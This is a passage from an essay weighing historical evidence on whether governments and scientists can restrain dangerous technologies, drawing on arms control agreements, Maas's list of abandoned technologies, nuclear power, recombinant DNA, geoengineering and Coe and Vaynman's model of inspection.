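None of these studies could assign treaties to countries at random, so the results depend on which countries sign. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Von Stein used an article of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty to test whether states comply because a treaty binds them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. If the states that join are mostly those that would have behaved well anyway, a simple comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and still constrain them, and that selection explained little of the gap between the two sides' estimates.

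Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. If governments mostly write treaties about their hardest problems, the countries that sign may do badly even when the treaty helps, just as hospital patients are sicker than people at home. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a survey of twenty years of research, describes a distinction between "benign" problems, where governments want the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests diverge. Some researchers class ozone depletion as benign for the European Community, which they think is why its members met their targets so quickly. Others call salt pollution in shared rivers malign, because the upstream country causes it and the downstream country suffers. Trade is closer to the benign end, so trade treaties may do better than human rights treaties even if they are no better drafted.

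Whether states sign treaties mainly where problems are hardest probably depends on the field. Some of the worst human rights offenders seem to sign human rights treaties. In arms control, the ban on blinding laser weapons suggests that states sign mainly where problems are easiest. If that ban is typical, the record makes weapons treaties look more effective than they are.

### Counts of arms control agreements

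There is a more direct count for weapons. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden held a two-day research sprint on its database of arms control agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how closely anyone checks that the parties comply.

- Under verified compliance, an independent body has the right to check what states report.
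- Under demonstrated compliance, states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Under consultation, parties can raise concerns but have no binding procedure for settling them.
- The rest have no oversight.

Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight, making them the largest group. A heading in the article misstates this as 40% of all regulated weapons. The difference is large, because one agreement might cover a few islands and another every chemical weapon on earth.

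Wan and colleagues also found that states concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which, New START, expired in February 2026. They think that verification needs both mutual trust and high mutual vulnerability, and that this combination lasted only from the late Cold War until the optimism that followed it faded. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty to fear from an arms race but very little trust in each other. If Wan and colleagues are right, verified agreements will stay rare until similar conditions return.

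These figures measure oversight, though, not whether the agreements worked. The laser protocol has no verification, yet nobody is known to have broken it. The top category also seems to be applied more loosely than it is defined. It includes the strategic arms talks of the 1970s (SALT), but the two superpowers checked those limits with their own satellites, without an independent body. The shortage of new verified agreements in the 2000s is partly what one would expect after a busy decade, since a verified ban on chemical weapons, for example, was already in place. That is a weaker explanation for the years since 2019, when verified treaties have lapsed without replacements.

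*Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (Lippert 2025) did score outcomes, and the results look much better. It covers agreements since 1918 that limited non-nuclear forces in Europe or kept them out of certain areas. Of the 37 that Lippert could rate, 18 were successes, 10 were failures and 4 were mixed. Changed circumstances made the other 5 obsolete, as when a defeated country that had accepted limits later became an ally. Twelve agreements are still in force. A success rate of about half is hard to reconcile with the view that arms control almost never works.

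But most of the successes either keep forces out of a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic, or restrict one or both sides after a war. The sample also includes six treaties in which rival powers at peace agreed to limit their own ships, missiles or tanks. These treaties are much closer to what people want for a powerful new technology.

| Treaty | Year | Lippert's rating |
|---|---|---|
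| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Mixed |
| First London Naval Treaty | 1930 | Failure |
| Anglo-German Naval Treaty | 1935 | Failure |
| Second London Naval Treaty | 1936 | Failure |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Mixed |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | Mixed |

None of the six treaties counts as a full success. The sample is small, and four of the treaties date from the two decades before the Second World War, so this doesn't establish a general rule. In my reading of the counts, it is still the best statistical support the pessimists have.

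### Rivals with different aims

The strategist Colin Gray often said that arms control works best when countries need it least, which is a reason to expect this pattern. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) develops this idea into a full argument. Countries that share political aims could easily agree to limit their weapons, but they have no reason to. The United States, for example, does not want an arms treaty with Britain or France. Countries that might fight each other do need limits, but the dispute that creates this need also makes it harder to reach an agreement.

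Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks that people who say even enemies share an interest in avoiding a ruinous war misunderstand America's rivals. The United States, he says, likes the existing international order and wants arms control to stabilise it, while Russia and China want to replace that order and are building up their forces to do so. A government in their position can gain from a treaty by cheating while the other side complies, or by using it to hold back a rival's technology.

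Trachtenberg's main example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American officials hoped that if both populations stayed undefended, the Soviet Union would see no need for a large offensive force. Instead, the greatest Soviet build-up of large missiles that could strike American forces came after the treaty. Gray also argued, in a 1993 article that Lippert summarises, that treaties can weaken democracies even before anyone cheats, because democracies put off buying weapons they expect an agreement to cover.

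The Soviet position in 1946 fits this account. Gromyko's demand for disarmament before inspection would have suited a government that planned to cheat. But it would also have suited one afraid of being the only government without a bomb, and two frightened governments could have reached the same deadlock. Baruch's order of steps favoured the United States just as heavily, and Trachtenberg would presumably not call the Americans of 1946 revisionists.

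Missile defence is also weaker evidence for Trachtenberg's view than it looks. The build-up followed the treaty, but this does not show that the treaty caused it or that the build-up would have been smaller without one. If the Soviet Union signed to slow American technology, it had a good reason to want the treaty to survive, and it was the United States that eventually withdrew. Lippert also replies to Gray that democracies often hold back on weapons anyway, to save money or please voters, and that without a treaty their rivals have no obligation to do the same.

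Gray's maxim is more plausible as a claim about degree. Hostile states do sign arms agreements, but hostility makes them demand more proof and accept less intrusion. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman also expect such agreements to be rare, but they don't assume that any state wants to overturn the existing order. They argue that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets.

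### Too early to know, too late to change

Gray's argument is about rival states. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that would arise even in a country with no enemies, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change the technology's course cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive.

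Cars are one of Collingridge's examples. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. There were so few cars that the commission could have recommended almost anything, but it had no way to foresee what mass car ownership would do to cities.

The part of the dilemma about ignorance applies poorly to weapons, because weapons are meant to cause harm. Bohr warned of a nuclear arms race a year before the first bomb test. The Red Cross knew the injuries blinding lasers would cause before any army had fielded them widely. Ignorance is a bigger obstacle with dual-use technologies, where the harm comes from uses the inventors did not have in mind.

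Entrenchment is harder to escape. In 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs, yet Congress was already nervous about sharing their secrets. Wan and colleagues similarly urge governments to act on military AI before armed forces rely on autonomous systems too heavily to accept limits on them. Still, the dilemma shows only that late control is difficult. Governments agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals after refrigerators had used them for about half a century. Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless either, and advised governments to favour technologies that they could still correct or abandon after a mistake.

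### Competition and inevitability

The boldest version of the pessimistic view comes from people who welcome its conclusion. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argue that nobody could prevent full automation. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the bottom.

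Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with one another also developed writing, metalworking and bureaucracy. They infer that a technology tends to appear soon after its prerequisites do, whoever is working on it, so stopping one inventor achieves little.

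Next they address the apparent exceptions. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but it could burn coal and gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons the proper test because nothing can replace them, and several countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The exception they take most seriously is human cloning. They answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation.

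Barnett and colleagues end up arguing only that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, which is a narrower claim than the image of the stream suggests. Their claim agrees with what Emery‑Xu and colleagues found about powerful military technologies that have no substitute.

In *Technocalvinism*, the technology founder Luke Drago objects that the claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology that arrived must have been decisive and that one that did not arrive must not have been. This is a fair complaint about how they handle cloning. But the claim could still be tested by first judging a technology's advantages from what governments and companies expected at the time, and then checking what they did. Barnett and colleagues do not attempt this.

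Drago also argues that governments can help to create substitutes. Wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time, and governments subsidised them until they could. If that is right, policy can sometimes supply a missing substitute, though it is hard to think of one for the atomic bomb that anyone could have subsidised in 1946. Drago's other complaint, that people who really believed in inevitability would not need to recruit engineers, is weaker, because Mechanize's founders openly say they want to hasten the outcome.

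Even if a technology is bound to appear, governments may still influence who has it and how they use it. Only nine of the world's nearly two hundred countries have nuclear weapons today, so the invention of the bomb did not determine how far it would spread. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Delay and regulation would provide most of what someone wants from governance if their aim is to have a few decades to prepare for a dangerous technology.

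Their evidence also comes mainly from inventions that succeeded. Hall, Héroult and Bell are famous because their work caught on, and no government was trying to stop them. When people decide against building a technology, there is usually no patent dispute and no inventor to remember, so a history of inventions will include very few of these cases.

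## The view that restraint is more common than it looks

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, thinks this gap in the record makes people too pessimistic. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, he argues that people remember new weapons and failed treaties much better than weapons that were proposed but never built. Anyone who relies on memory will therefore underestimate how often governments and companies hold back.

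An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose governments and companies had strong reasons to build 100 technologies, but built only 60 and held back from the other 40. If historians write about 90% of the built technologies but only 25% of the unbuilt ones, they will cover 54 built technologies and 10 unbuilt ones. A reader would conclude that governments and companies held back about 16% of the time, when they actually did so 40% of the time.

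According to Maas, cases of restraint can drop out of the record in several ways. Officials may have ended a project without leaving any public trace. A technology may be so absent today that nobody realises it was ever an option. Historians may also misread a decision they know about, because they assume that a technology nobody built could never have worked, since otherwise the government would have raced to build it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why developers abandon AI systems, notes a similar gap in the literature on responsible AI, which includes little work on systems that never reached users.

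But secrecy can also bias the count the other way. A government can renounce a weapon in public and develop it in private, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and it will look restrained until somebody finds out. And the undercounting argument shows only that the usual count is too low. Estimating by how much requires looking at cases.

### Maas's list of candidates

Maas has gathered about 160 cases of technological restraint. He put the list online while he was still working on it, and he calls it a preliminary longlist, with many entries that need much more analysis. It covers technologies that people delayed, refused, or developed and then abandoned, whether they decided alone, agreed with others or were forced to. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well its lessons carry over to advanced AI, and he calls those ratings subjective.

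Some of the examples in his essay are long delays. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they believed, wrongly, that Parliament had outlawed them. Other examples are projects that governments considered and dropped:

- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material meant for use as a weapon.
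- The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never left the drawing board.
- The United States decided against cruise missiles powered by nuclear ramjets and against several space-based missile defences.
- A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet.

He also counts most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began.

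The list doesn't show how common restraint is, because it contains only candidate cases of restraint. Calculating a rate would also require a list of the tempting technologies that people built. The 160 cases could be a large or a tiny share of all tempting technologies.

Some of the entries had also gone well past the design stage. In Project Westford, the United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals before abandoning the idea. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but weather control itself did not end. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes research by Zahar Koretsky, who found that the US government largely stopped funding cloud seeding after a public outcry, yet people still use it on a small scale against drought.

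The most damaging objection concerns motive, and Gietelink Oldenziel, a reader of the essay, raised it about early electric cars. These once had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. Maas attributes their decline to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel found this deeply implausible. He thinks the batteries were not good enough until lithium-ion cells arrived, and points out that average energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020.

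Electric cars are not an example of restraint, whether buyers rejected them for their batteries or their image. Either the technology did not work well enough, or buyers preferred the image of a petrol engine and bought what they wanted. Maas's account has some merit, because engineering and image are hard to separate. Drivers may have thought electric cars feminine partly because the cars made only short trips, and more buyers might have funded better batteries.

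Maas acknowledges that officials sometimes dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and sometimes because of political instability or infighting. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure only "in a few cases". His list is good evidence that many technologies that once looked inevitable never arrived, but far fewer of its cases show people rejecting a technology for the sort of reason a regulator could use.

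### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower category that would exclude the electric car. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a situation where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of worries about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This definition excludes a firm that cancels a product for fear of bankruptcy and an army that cancels a weapon because it keeps breaking down.

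The group finds cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading related work, then picks promising ones to investigate. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three cases that the group has investigated and about a dozen plausible ones that it has not, such as ozone-depleting chemicals, human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Excalibur, one of the missile-defence projects that Maas counts as restraint, is listed separately, among other failures to pursue a technology that seemed to be in someone's interest.

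Jeffrey Heninger investigated the three cases in 2023. His estimates of the value forgone are rough, usually to the nearest factor of ten.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries and international bodies | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
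| Nuclear power | Some countries | Billions to tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands to tens of thousands of lives | Referendums, government decisions and safety rules |
| Challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives in total | Ethics review |

Nuclear power is the best supported of these cases, because countries with similar technology made opposite choices. In *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), Heninger contrasts France, which gets 70% of its electricity from reactors, with Italy, which voted against nuclear power in 1987 after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later Italian government tried to revive nuclear power, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

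Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and about 1,100 early deaths from air pollution. The gain from avoiding nuclear waste and accidents was worth $0.2 billion. (Many Germans would put a much higher price on the risk of an accident. They would also have been living near the reactors, so their worry was not entirely about other people.)

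The American case is weaker evidence of restraint. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because the regulator kept adding safety rules. Heninger is unsure whether opponents intended this or the regulator had no reason to care whether plants were built. If it was unintended, it wasn't restraint. He also bases his figure of $16 billion a year on the assumption that cheaper reactors would replace coal for a fifth of the country's electricity. If they replaced natural gas, the direct saving would be marginal.

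The estimate for vaccines allows too little time to prepare challenge trials, in which doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. Such a trial takes about two months to show whether the vaccine works. The organisation 1DaySooner found 38,000 people willing to take part for Covid-19, but researchers ran only one challenge trial, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Heninger's study of challenge trials (2023) puts the time lost at two months, assuming that all the preparation could have been finished by July 2020. But he also writes that preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, and eight at best. Eight months of preparation from January 2020, followed by a two-month trial, would have ended in November, about when the ordinary trials finished.

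So challenge trials might have saved almost no time, unless researchers had prepared before the pandemic or taken much larger risks with the volunteers. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a more favourable estimate of one to eight months. The restraint was also only partial, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials for other purposes between 1970 and 2018.

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt these cases is a more general one, uncertainty about who would capture the value. Society might have gained a trillion dollars from an earlier vaccine, but Pfizer would have gained a few billion. The ethics boards that had to approve a trial would have gained almost nothing, and would have taken the blame if a volunteer had died.

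This makes the cases weaker examples of self-denial but arguably better examples of governance. The companies had a strong incentive to hurry, but people without that incentive made the decision. This kind of rule can work even if nobody is especially virtuous. It can also block things that should go ahead, as Heninger and Korzekwa both suspect happened here.

### Recombinant DNA

The biologists who stopped work on recombinant DNA were the ones who most wanted to continue it. The technique joins genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists saw its promise, but also saw that disease-causing bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or harmless microbes might pick up genes that cause cancer. The work needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories, so a leak could reach people living nearby.

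Paul Berg of Stanford University met several colleagues to discuss the danger. One of them, David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later said of certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all". In 1974 the group published an open letter asking biologists everywhere to pause such research, and most did. In February 1975 a larger group met at Asilomar. It recommended extending the pause and proposed a way to assess the risk of experiments and contain the dangerous ones. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these proposals the core of its rules for the scientists it funded.

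The biologists paused even though they had the technique and wanted the results, and the work grew into an industry once the rules were in place. But the pause lasted only about two years, and they never meant to give up the technology. This is good evidence that competitors can stop together for a short time while they work out how to proceed safely, but it does little to show that they would stop permanently.

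*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, treats the Asilomar meeting as a small part of a much longer process, most of which involved the public. Critics usually say that the scientists policed themselves and kept everyone else out. Almost everybody at the meeting worked in the life sciences, and many hoped to prevent regulation by outsiders.

On the evening the NIH announced its rules, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a hearing on whether the city should allow the research at all. A review board then met twice a week through the autumn, questioned the scientists and held public debates. If the board failed to agree, the research faced a complete ban. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance. Residents had asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the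 federal rules. Similar groups in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and other towns also worked out local rules.

The critics are right about substance as well as manners. The NIH rules applied only to researchers with NIH money, which left out private companies without it, while a city can regulate any laboratory within its limits. Cambridge's stricter rules did not drive the work away, and the city became one of the world's centres of biotechnology. Still, the scientists were the first to raise the alarm and to stop. The mayor's hearing came two years after their letter, and without the letter the residents might not have known there was anything to discuss.

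Self-restraint by scientists had gone much worse in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission so their findings would not help enemies build a bomb. At first, physicists who wanted credit for their discoveries refused. Some journals later held papers back, and Soviet physicists noticed that articles on fission were disappearing from an American journal. They took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to act. The biologists of 1974 could explain their reasons publicly because they had no enemy to hide them from.

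### Solar geoengineering up to 2026

Solar geoengineering, in its most discussed form, means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the earth, much as a large volcanic eruption does. According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), climate models consistently show that it could begin to lower global temperatures within months, though its effect on regional rainfall is uncertain. It looks cheap, with a direct cost that Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the possible benefit to the world.

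Opponents of solar geoengineering have worked at three levels, and success at each one has blocked the next. The first was publication. Until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, wrote openly about it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. The next level was outdoor experiments. SCoPEx, a project to release mineral dust over Sweden, ended in 2021 after opposition from the Indigenous Saami people and others. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that a test of sea-salt spray in Alameda, California, stopped in 2024 when residents complained that nobody had consulted them.

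The last level is deployment. Governments say they cannot consider it without knowing the risks, but opponents stop the experiments that would measure those risks. Korzekwa notes that this is circular, since one reason people give for opposing experiments is that nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

There is therefore good evidence that scientists held back from researching geoengineering, but only weak evidence that anyone held back from deploying it. Scientists clearly wanted to study the subject, because they started as soon as one prominent colleague had done so, and no new invention explains the jump in papers. But no government has tried to cool the planet and been stopped. Heninger estimates that a large country would see a net gain of about $10 billion a year, which is not overwhelming for a country of that size, and Korzekwa is unsurprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering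 while the costs of warming are still fairly low. Smaller actors may be unable to deploy it. According to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the planet's temperature.

The restraint on solar geoengineering research is weakening. A few years ago, hundreds of academics backed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which called for governments to stop funding it. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a three-day summit on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company that hopes to sell the technology to governments, has raised $75 million. Make Sunsets, a small American firm, already releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits",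 according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026).

International law does little to restrain companies developing solar geoengineering. Countries have brought two resolutions on the subject to the UN Environment Assembly, which adopted neither. The Convention on Biological Diversity amounts in practice to a moratorium on large-scale use, but it does not explicitly forbid small commercial experiments. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that Stardust planned to begin outdoor tests as early as April. The new investment suggests that scientists had been resisting a real temptation, but also that their taboo does not bind investors.

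### Telling restraint from lack of interest

These cases suggest some checks for whether a technology was really restrained. Somebody able to build it should have wanted it, and should have shown this at the time by spending money, drawing up plans or applying for permission. Some person or body should have stopped them, for reasons other than cost or failure. The most useful check is what happened where the obstacle was missing or after it went away, because that comparison is harder to fake than a stated reason. Electric cars came back when batteries improved, so batteries had probably been the obstacle. A taboo had probably held back research on geoengineering, since papers on it multiplied when the taboo broke.

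| Case | What happened without the obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Early electric cars | They returned with better batteries | Not restraint |
| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | France kept its reactors | Restraint |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Research resumed and an industry grew | Restraint, but brief |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 | Researchers ran one after vaccines were approved | Partial restraint, with an uncertain cost |
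| Geoengineering research | Papers rose from one or two a year to over 50 | Restraint, now weakening |
| Geoengineering deployment | No government has tried it | Too early to say |
| "Death dust" and the 10-gigaton bomb | No clear comparison | Unknown |

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit, is about to become a better test of restraint. It is illegal in 70 countries, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). When the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of two girls, other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison for three years. But the older editing tool sometimes caused large unintended changes, even the loss of a whole chromosome, so few parents would have had much reason to want their embryos edited.

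Laws against making gene-edited babies have so far mostly forbidden something that did not work well, but the technology is improving. In two 2026 studies, researchers edited human embryos far more precisely than before, although safe use is still some way off. Several startups have shown interest in using the technology in pregnancies, and one of them, Origin Genomics, suggests that it may be time to reconsider the ban (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). If the laws survive once the technology works well, that will be much stronger evidence of restraint.

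Almost none of the surviving cases involved a treaty. Italian voters and the German cabinet decided against nuclear power. Biologists, a funding agency and some city councils settled the rules for recombinant DNA. Ethics boards delayed the vaccine trials, and scientists and protesters delayed geoengineering. Counts of international agreements leave out these cases, which supports the view that the record is better than it looks.

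The same fact limits what these cases can show about rivals. Italy paid more for its electricity because it gave up reactors, but France did not become a military threat by keeping its own. A biologist who paused for two years risked only losing a discovery to a competitor. So these cases do not refute the narrower pessimistic claim that nobody gives up a technology that offers a quick and decisive advantage.

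To refute this claim, Maas would need an example of a government that believed a weapon would give it such an advantage, could have built it, and refused. The most likely examples are the military entries on his list and the nuclear programmes that states abandoned, but governments' motives are also hardest to establish in those cases. Teller's giant bomb, for instance, may have gone unbuilt because officials feared what it would do, or because no target was large enough to require it.

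## The view that success depends on identifiable conditions

Pessimists and optimists argue about how often governance works. A third group of researchers is more interested in why it works in some cases and not in others. For example, armies gave up poisoned bullets but kept nuclear missiles, and there may be reasons for this that someone could have identified beforehand.

### What makes a weapon easier to control

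In their CNAS study, Scharre and Lamberth group the conditions into desirability, which is how much states want a limit, and feasibility, which is how well they could make one work. They expect arms control to be most likely to succeed when both are high.

Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against its perceived horror. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes gruesome wounds, kills civilians indiscriminately, makes a crisis more likely to turn into a war, or threatens the people in power, as crossbows and early guns did. Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most, because states put their own security first. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but nothing else can do what they do, so the states that have them keep them. Gas is also useful, because even the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which spoil their aim and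 make it hard to see and breathe. But most armies decided this was not worth the suffering, or the risk that the enemy would use gas on them.

Feasibility has four parts:

- Clarity. Everyone understands "no gas". A rule that allows a weapon in some circumstances and forbids it in others invites armies to stretch the exceptions.
- Ability to comply. Rules of the 1930s told submarine crews to bring a merchant ship's people to safety before sinking it. A small submarine could rarely do that without exposing itself, and compliance collapsed in the Second World War.
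- Verification. Inspectors are optional, as long as states have some way of seeing what their rivals are doing.
- The number of states needed. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit long-range missiles between themselves. A weapon that dozens of countries can make needs dozens of signatures.

Earlier bans also make later ones easier. Ancient taboos on poison probably helped the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the 1997 landmine treaty probably helped the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Legal form hardly seems to matter. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, whose members have restricted exports useful for chemical and biological weapons since 1985. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains states more than law does. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a bayonet with a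 saw-toothed back after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one.

Crootof and another legal scholar, Sean Watts, had already drawn up similar lists, and both put a weapon's effectiveness first. Watts adds that a weapon is hard to ban once armies have deployed it widely, and that states seldom ban weapons whose wounds an ordinary field hospital can treat. Crootof adds that a weapon is harder to ban when it is the only way to achieve some goal. She also expects narrow bans to work better than broad ones, and considers public campaigns useful but "far from decisive".

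Scharre and Lamberth's list differs from Watts's on weapons that upset the balance of power. Scharre and Lamberth treat such disruption as a reason for states to want control. Watts agrees that powerful states try to suppress disruptive weapons, but he finds that they rarely succeed. The difference matters for any powerful new technology, because disruption gives leading states a reason to want a limit and other states a reason to refuse it.

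### How 44 attempts turned out

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian law to efforts made this century, and give a short verdict on each. The verdicts fall roughly into these groups.

| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 14 | Poison, weapons in Antarctica, blinding lasers |
| Generally successful, with some exceptions | 7 | Spread of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, landmines |
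| Successful with some other qualification | 4 | Expanding bullets, anti-satellite weapons |
| Mixed or partial | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Interwar naval limits, missile defences |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarines, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows, fire-tipped weapons and concealed weapons |

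Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 25 (about 61%) were successes of some kind, and 34% were unqualified successes. Both rates are much higher than a pessimist would expect, but they depend heavily on how each outcome was judged and on what counts as one attempt.

The verdicts come from Scharre's 2020 doctoral dissertation. They are brief verbal judgements, with no published rules for telling a "mixed" result from a "generally successful" one. The ban on cluster munitions shows how much such judgements can vary. Scharre rates it "generally successful, with some exceptions" in the table, but in the text he calls it less successful than the landmine ban, whose record he describes as mixed. Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia have all used cluster munitions since 2008, and none joined the treaty. The ban therefore looks closer to a failure on the third of the five tests, whether the actors that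 matter complied.

The rows also vary widely in how much they cover. Five Russian-American agreements on strategic nuclear arms, negotiated over four decades, share a single row. The Outer Space Treaty has two, one for weapons of mass destruction in space and another for weapons on the moon. Counting each agreement separately would change the percentages, so they depend partly on how the agreements are grouped.

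The table offers some support for the conditions. It lists three attempts to regulate how armed forces use a weapon rather than ban it, covering submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons. Two failed and the third had mixed results, as the point about clarity would suggest. All four bans on putting weapons in a particular place succeeded, but they covered Antarctica, the moon, the seabed and outer space, where few armed forces had much use for weapons.

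The row on strategic nuclear arms is more interesting because those weapons clearly matter. The two superpowers kept them but agreed to cap them. So even if states never surrender a decisive advantage, they can still agree to useful limits.

### Inspectors who see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, focus on one of these conditions, verification, and work out its logic in much more detail. They start by asking why rivals so rarely agree to limit their arms when arming is so expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals who both build up their forces often end up in the same position relative to each other, only poorer, so they should both prefer an agreement that preserves this position for less money.

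The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state that means to comply could prove it by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. With inspections that thorough, neither side would need to trust the other, even if one wanted to overturn the international order. Coe and Vaynman are replying directly to Trachtenberg and Gray, who think conflicting aims doom arms control.

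In this account, states don't open up to inspection because inspectors inevitably see more than they came to check. Someone who visits a base to check for banned missiles also learns how the base is guarded and what else is kept there. Monitoring open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets, which would weaken the monitored state. This problem is known as the transparency-security trade-off. If the secrets are valuable enough, the inspecting state may prefer to abandon the deal and use them in an attack or an arms build-up.

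The severity of the problem depends partly on the weapon. Plants that make nuclear explosives are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the explosive into a bomb is quick, and a country could do it at almost any military base under cover of ordinary explosives testing, so a ban on that step would require inspectors at many bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspections of those bases could have revealed potential bombing targets to the United States.

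The risk of admitting inspectors also varies by country. A government that hides the condition of its army and economy, and runs the relevant factories through the military, has far more to lose from a visit than a state with a free press and privately owned factories, where fewer secrets are left for an inspector to find.

### The conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, two states bargain over a set of disputed issues. One, the arming state, can secretly try to build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, watches for this and can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The model treats all these responses alike, as "conflict".

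In each period, the monitor either starts a conflict or offers a settlement. The arming state chooses whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to work on the weapon. Everyone finds out at once if the work succeeds, but until then the monitor may or may not detect it. Under a deal, the monitor offers better terms than it otherwise would and withdraws them if it catches the arming state cheating.

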